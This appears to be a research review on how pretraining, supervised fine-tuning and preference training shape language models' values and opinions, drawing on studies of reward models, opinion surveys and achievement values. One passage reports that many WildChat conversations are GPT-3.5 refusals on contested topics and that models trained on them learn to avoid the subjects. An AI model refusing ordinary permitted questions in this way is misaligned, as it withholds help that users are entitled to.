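Reward models might lose what they inherit from their starting models if they are trained on enough comparisons. To test this, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the small Gemma and Llama chat models, using the same preference data and settings for both. Any difference between the resulting reward models had to come from the starting models.

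With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then persisted. The Gemma-based model came to score words such as "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "families" and "marriages" higher and "decision" lower. The raters' choices moved both models towards each other.

In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another source, more data narrowed the difference between Gemma and Llama, which became small at around 100,000. But a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even further towards communion than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from both of the others after 106,000 comparisons. Two reward models that another team had built on Gemma and Llama still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. That team used a method designed to preserve the language model's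 original abilities, which may have preserved its preferences too. Christian and colleagues' runs used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small addition to the network and leaves the original weights unchanged, so full retraining might erase more of the original preferences.

These results mean that pretraining can influence the finished assistant in two ways: through the assistant's own starting point and through the reward model's scores, which mix the raters' preferences with those of the language model underneath. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model therefore wouldn't leave the raters' preferences as the only influence.

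*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar persistence in finished models, measured with a test of tact. In one scenario, a person has tasted a friend's cake and privately gives it between one and five stars. The model chooses which of eight phrases, such as "not amazing", the person would say. From many of these choices, Murthy and colleagues estimated how much weight the model gives to being informative, to being kind, and to how the speaker will come across.

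Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama chat models on two preference datasets, using two training methods. The weight the models gave to kindness and information changed most in the first quarter of training. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data moved both models towards kindness, and a synthetic dataset moved both towards information, but Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did throughout. They conclude that the choice of starting model may matter more than the choice of preference data or method. However, the developers of Qwen and Llama had already fine-tuned these starting models, so the lasting difference may not come from pretraining.

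### From agency to achievement

The Llama result suggests that pretraining instills what Schwartz calls Self-Direction more than Achievement. The whole words that most distinguish the small Llama model from Gemma include "Freedom", "Information", "Beauty", "Knowledge" and "Discovery". Most of these fit Self-Direction, which people nearly everywhere rate highly. None of the top 15 tokens is a word about success or work.

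"Success" does appear near the top once. After Christian and colleagues trained their Llama-based reward model on the 77,000 comparisons, its five highest-scoring tokens included "LOVE" and a form of "success" typical of computer code. Neither was in the top five at the first checkpoint. It would be rash to conclude from this one token that preference data, not pretraining, raised the score for success, because the same final list included "groot".

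Llama-based models favor agency more than Gemma-based ones do, but that doesn't necessarily make them achievement-oriented in absolute terms. In both families, the average top ten contains more communion words than agency words, much as people rank Benevolence above Achievement. Christian and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so it is unclear how either family compares with people. If most people would answer "love", the Llama-based models might be more agentic than people and the Gemma-based ones close to normal, but if many would answer "freedom", the Llama-based models might be close to normal and the Gemma-based ones less agentic.

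Other measures do not match this one either. In Zhang and colleagues' ranking, Achievement came first for two small Llama models, which seems to fit. But it also came first for two small Qwen models, although the Qwen-based reward model leaned furthest towards communion. In Murthy and colleagues' test, Qwen gave slightly less weight to kindness than Llama did. The noun a model chooses for the greatest thing in the world may reveal little about how it responds to someone who has baked a bad cake, or what it would tell someone with a free summer.

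The split also counts against the simplest text explanation. Google and Meta are both American companies, so if the Western origin of web text were enough to give a model agentic values, Gemma and Llama should both have them to about the same degree. Western text could still explain what the two share, such as the high rank of communion words, but something more specific must explain the difference. The companies may have mixed or filtered their corpora differently, and they also chose different network designs and training procedures. The study shows that the preference was present by the end of pretraining, but not whether the text, the network design or the training procedure produced it.

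## At which stage of training does the value profile appear?

Christian and colleagues traced a preference for agency words to base models. Researchers compare models before and after each stage of training to find out whether opinions on politics, religion and family life appear as early. Their results suggest that base models can express a wide range of opinions, that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) sets most of a model's default positions, and that the preference data developers commonly use afterwards changes those positions less. None of these studies measured achievement, though one included questions about work-life balance.

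### Base models and tuned models in 2023

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), is an influential early comparison. They built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center surveys on subjects such as guns, privacy and health. They recorded the probability that each of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs gave to each answer, then compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States.

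The score for a question is 1 − *W*/(*N* − 1), where *W* is the Wasserstein distance between the group's answers and the model's, and *N* is the number of options. Suppose a group splits evenly between the first two of four options, and a model puts all its probability on the second. Half the probability would have to move one step, so *W* is 0.5 and the score is 1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83.

The base models best matched Americans who were lower-income, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic. OpenAI's models with further training better matched liberal, well-educated and high-income people. One of them, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, and it put more than 99% on approving of Joe Biden. Groups of Americans are never so unanimous, and this model matched the public as a whole worse than OpenAI's base model did.

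Santurkar and colleagues noted that the groups OpenAI's tuned models resembled "line up with" the InstructGPT contractors, many of whom were young and had degrees. This looks like direct support for the rater explanation, because the models' opinions moved toward the raters' after the raters became involved.

However, the resemblance covers only age, ethnicity and education, while the models had also shifted on income, politics and religion. Four of the 18 contractors who gave a nationality came from Bangladesh, a mostly Muslim country, yet American Muslims were among the groups that OpenAI's tuned models matched less well. All nine models matched people over 65 poorly. Santurkar and colleagues point out that OpenAI had almost no raters of that age, but the base models, which were trained without raters, also matched this group poorly.

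AI21's tuned model is a stronger counterexample because AI21 also trained it on human feedback, but it still resembled the base models. So human feedback doesn't always make a model answer like a rich liberal, though AI21 may have used different raters or trained its model less.

Even for OpenAI's models, comparing base and tuned versions can't isolate the raters' effect. OpenAI tuned its models using example answers, written instructions, customers' prompts and comparisons of answers, and the tuned models may not have started from the base models in the study. Any of these differences could have changed the opinions. Researchers have to train the models themselves to separate the effects.

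### Following one model through training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained base versions of Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion) and saved copies as training progressed. They tested each copy on 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The questions came from prompts participants had written for PRISM. Each copy answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.

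For SFT, they used two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an earlier OpenAI model wrote. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and this probability was already close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca hardly changed its neutrality (+0.01) but made it more supportive of immigration (+0.15).

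These changes fit the content of the datasets. In WildChat, 72.3% of the examples related to the test questions were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. Developers generally use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the models picked up these positions as a side effect. Bhatia and colleagues also cite a 2026 blog post by Engels and colleagues, which reports that SFT plays a similarly large role in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini.

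Next they trained the SFT models on preference data, using three methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a separate reward model and penalizes movement away from the SFT model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns directly from the comparisons but still measures its changes against the SFT model. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) also learns directly from the comparisons but doesn't use the SFT model as a reference.

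On UltraFeedback, one of the two preference datasets, DPO changed no stance on abortion, immigration or climate action by more than 0.13, and PPO changed none by more than 0.20. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, but that understates the effect of SimPO, which raised support for climate action by 0.27 and for immigration by 0.18. The immigration increase was slightly larger than the one SFT on Alpaca had produced in the small Llama model.

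The training settings also favoured SFT. Its learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the network, was 40 times that of PPO and SimPO. WildChat supplied about 256,000 training examples, compared with about 61,000 preference pairs. Bhatia and colleagues took most of these settings from common practice, so their results are a fair guide to what usually happens, but they don't show that preferences inherently have a weaker effect than example answers.

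### Who chose the preferred answers?

A null result from preference data is evidence about human raters only if people made the choices. A language model rated the answers in UltraFeedback, but the other dataset, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, contains the choices of the American crowdworkers described earlier. Training on it also left the small Llama model's stance on abortion largely unchanged, so the null result covers one group of human raters.

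However, Bhatia and colleagues found that in both datasets, the answers those raters preferred and the ones they rejected usually took nearly the same stance and differed mostly in length, tone or style.

The same problem would weaken any signal about achievement. Suppose 1% of 60,908 pairs, or about 609, compare an ambitious reply with a restful one, and raters choose the ambitious reply 60% of the time. They would prefer the ambitious reply in about 365 pairs and the restful one in about 244, a difference of about 120 in a dataset where nearly all the remaining pairs teach the model something else.

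To test the effect of a clearer choice between answers, Bhatia and colleagues had a Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained one set of models with every supporting answer marked as preferred, and another set with the labels reversed. The table shows how much the rewarded stance changed in the small Llama model they had first fine-tuned on WildChat.

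| Topic and rewarded stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Work-life balance and labour rights, support | 0.00 | +0.50 | +0.27 |
| Work-life balance and labour rights, oppose | +0.04 | +0.30 | +0.02 |

DPO could therefore overturn the neutral position this model had learned from WildChat, including on work. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing achievement values, and it shows that sufficiently one-sided preference data can change how a model talks about work. Real raters would rarely be so consistent. People can also favour work-life balance and labour rights while valuing success. For example, an ambitious surgeon might want both shorter shifts and a professorship.

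The PPO column shows that real training can stop far short of the ideal case in the earlier calculation of how training exaggerates raters' preferences. In that calculation, a penalty of 0.05 turned even a slight majority into almost uniform answers. Bhatia and colleagues used the same penalty and completely one-sided preferences, yet the model barely changed.

They attribute the differences between the three methods to the mathematics of each one. But DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of the other two, which could explain much of its larger effect. PPO also had larger reported effects on models first fine-tuned on Alpaca, where it raised opposition to work-life balance and labour rights by 0.32 and opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54. The published changes for Llama and Qwen in that condition are identical to the second decimal place, so one set is probably a copying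 error. Even so, it would be unsafe to conclude that PPO always preserves what SFT taught.

### Can later training undo the first stage?

If SFT sets a model's opinions, a developer might still hope to correct them later with a balanced group of raters. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such corrections work. The researchers selected OpinionQA questions on which two groups of Americans, divided by party (200 questions), education (156) or religion (104), gave different majority answers. For each pair of groups, they built eleven training sets, in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

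They fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 on these sets. When they asked the same questions in different words, the models' answers were more one-sided than the training sets. For example, a set with 70% Democratic answers would produce a model that sided with Democrats more than 70% of the time. The models also shifted, though less, on questions that the training sets didn't cover. The exaggeration mostly disappeared when they reasoned before answering, but the models still followed whichever group supplied more of the examples.

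Liu and colleagues then took eleven copies of Llama, ranging from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic in their answers, and trained them again. A second round of SFT could bring every copy to an even balance with training sets of 40% to 60% Democratic answers. With DPO, a balanced set left the copies close to where they had started, and the most partisan copies needed a clear majority of answers from the other side. In some training sequences that included a form of reinforcement learning, some copies stayed unbalanced whatever the mixture of answers.

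A company could therefore recruit a balanced group of raters and still get a lopsided model because its example answers were lopsided. The experiment was more concentrated than normal training, since its training sets consisted of multiple-choice opinion questions. But the exaggeration persisted when Liu and colleagues mixed in ordinary tasks, and also when they started from chat models instead of base models.

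### How the variety disappears

Base models learn from text that contains many kinds of opinions, so it isn't obvious why SFT should leave them with such narrow defaults. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) measures how much variety remains after each stage of training. Ziaei gave models descriptions, each about 60 words long, of individual World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries. The descriptions included each person's age, religion and position on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. The models then answered six survey questions as those people. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of a model's answers by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's.

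The models in the table are Meta's Llama 3.1 70B base model and three successive versions of Tulu 3 built from it.

| Stage | WEIRD countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After SFT | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference optimization | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.83 | 0.45 |

SFT reduced the variety of answers for both groups of countries, but much more for the non-WEIRD ones, and the later stages restored little of it. Other companies' finished models showed a similar gap between the groups, except Qwen 3.5 9B. Its gap was at most 0.08, so SFT doesn't always have this effect. In the extreme case, GPT-4o gave the same answer for every respondent when asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. Kenyans averaged 3.44 on that question's ten-point scale, where 1 means "never".

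Some of the base model's variety may be noise. It matched a respondent's exact answer 50.3% of the time, slightly less often than a program that always chose each question's most common answer (52.6%). But the distribution of its answers was closer to people's than that of any other model in the study, so its answers can't have been entirely random.

Ziaei measures the spread of answers, not their average. A model could give the same answer for every Nigerian it imitates, and that answer could be the typical Nigerian one. The study therefore shows that SFT made the imitation of non-WEIRD people more stereotyped, but not that it moved the model's own default towards WEIRD opinions. None of the six questions was about work or success.

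Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, also found that training after the base stage can affect populations unequally. This training widened the performance gap between English dialects from about 1% to as much as 17.1%, but most of the models also improved on two question-answering tasks in languages other than English.

Ryan and colleagues also used Starling, an open reward model, to score answers to "Where are you from?" On average, it scored 99.4% of other countries below the United States, and it gave low scores to countries in the Middle East and Africa. The rankings used to train Starling may have favored American answers, or Starling may have inherited the preference from the language model it was built on. Scoring "I am from the USA" highly is also very different from favoring American views on how to live.

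### What remains from pretraining

Pretraining may still matter even though SFT changes a model's positions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares base and chat versions of seven model families. In all seven base models, the internal activity already distinguished five kinds of moral language. Later training strengthened or weakened these distinctions differently in each family, but did not introduce them. A model can recognize moral language without favouring a particular moral view. SFT may therefore select among views that a model has already learned to represent.

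Values that developers deliberately add through text can also survive later training, depending on its content. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes models that learned compassion for animals during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT. Training for helpfulness then weakened this compassion, while training on programming preserved it. The result held for two datasets and two training methods. Training for helpfulness might instead strengthen achievement-oriented values learned from text, because helping users often means helping them succeed.

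Bhatia and colleagues left pretraining out of their experiments. They cite a 2026 post by Minder and colleagues, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, as early work on separating the effects of pretraining from those of later stages.

### Answers borrowed from earlier models

Both SFT datasets in Bhatia and colleagues' study contain answers from older OpenAI models. Alpaca started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and text-davinci-003 generated about 52,000 more. Santurkar and colleagues found that this model's answers almost unanimously favoured Joe Biden. A Llama model trained on Alpaca can therefore pick up an OpenAI model's opinions.

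Caution is the clearest trait that models learn from WildChat. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of its neutral conversations and classed 62% as refusals, which they attribute to GPT-3.5. Neutral conversations make up 72.3% of those on these topics, so if the sample is typical, about 45% of the total are refusals. A model trained on them may seem to have a moderate opinion about immigration when it has only learned to avoid the subject.

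Removing opinions from the borrowed answers may not be enough to stop this. Liu and colleagues took Llama models that they had trained to favour one group of Americans or the other and used them as teachers for smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models. The teachers answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test collections, on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics, and the students were trained on these answers. In every combination, each student agreed with the group its teacher favoured more than the student of the opposing teacher did, even when the students were trained only on the mathematics answers.

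The teachers had unusually strong leanings, so an ordinary chatbot would probably pass on less. Still, models from ten developers agreed often in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study of personal dilemmas, and one simple explanation is that several of those developers may have trained on similar chatbots' answers.

Inheritance also makes the rival explanations harder to tell apart. If a new model answers like an educated liberal because it learned from text-davinci-003, it is still unclear whether text-davinci-003's opinions came from OpenAI's raters, its instructions or its pretraining text. Achievement-oriented advice could be inherited the same way. If GPT-3.5 usually answered questions about free time with schedules and targets, later models trained on WildChat would learn to do so too. Bhatia and colleagues classified the dataset only by stances on their 11 topics, so their results can't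 show how common such answers are.

### Tracking achievement through the stages

Much of Bhatia and colleagues' design would work for studying achievement values, but with different questions. Asking whether a model supports work-life balance invites a policy opinion. Researchers would do better to ask what someone should do with a free summer and judge whether each answer treats success, productivity, enjoyment or rest as the aim. They would need people's answers to the same questions for comparison. They would also have to judge the training examples in the same way, because the match between the stances in the datasets and those of the models was the best evidence that SFT had caused the change.

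The first measurement should come from a base model whose corpus predates chatbots, since neither raters nor answers borrowed from chatbots could explain a preference it already showed. Researchers could then fine-tune copies of it on the same prompts with three sets of answers, one written by people who score high on Schwartz's Achievement value, one by people who score low on it, and one by an existing chatbot. For the preference stage, they could use the paired replies proposed in the discussion of raters, with learning rates similar enough to compare it fairly with SFT.

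They would also need a copy trained on unrelated text, because almost any training can change a model's survey answers. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) trained a small multilingual model on only 2,000 sentences at a time and tested it on 237 statements based on the World Values Survey, including one about whether it is important to do interesting work. Training on Wikipedia and news text changed 7% to 35% of the answers, and training on the Bible and the Quran changed 9% to 43%. Among the news sources, Reuters tended to change the most answers, even though they had included it as the politically neutral one.

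Choenni and colleagues suggest that the meaning of the text may not be the main cause of such changes. In Bhatia and colleagues' larger models, the changes followed the content of the examples, so this doubt applies less to them. But if a copy trained on recipes also began to recommend qualifications and weekly targets, researchers could not attribute the change in the other copies to anyone's views on success.
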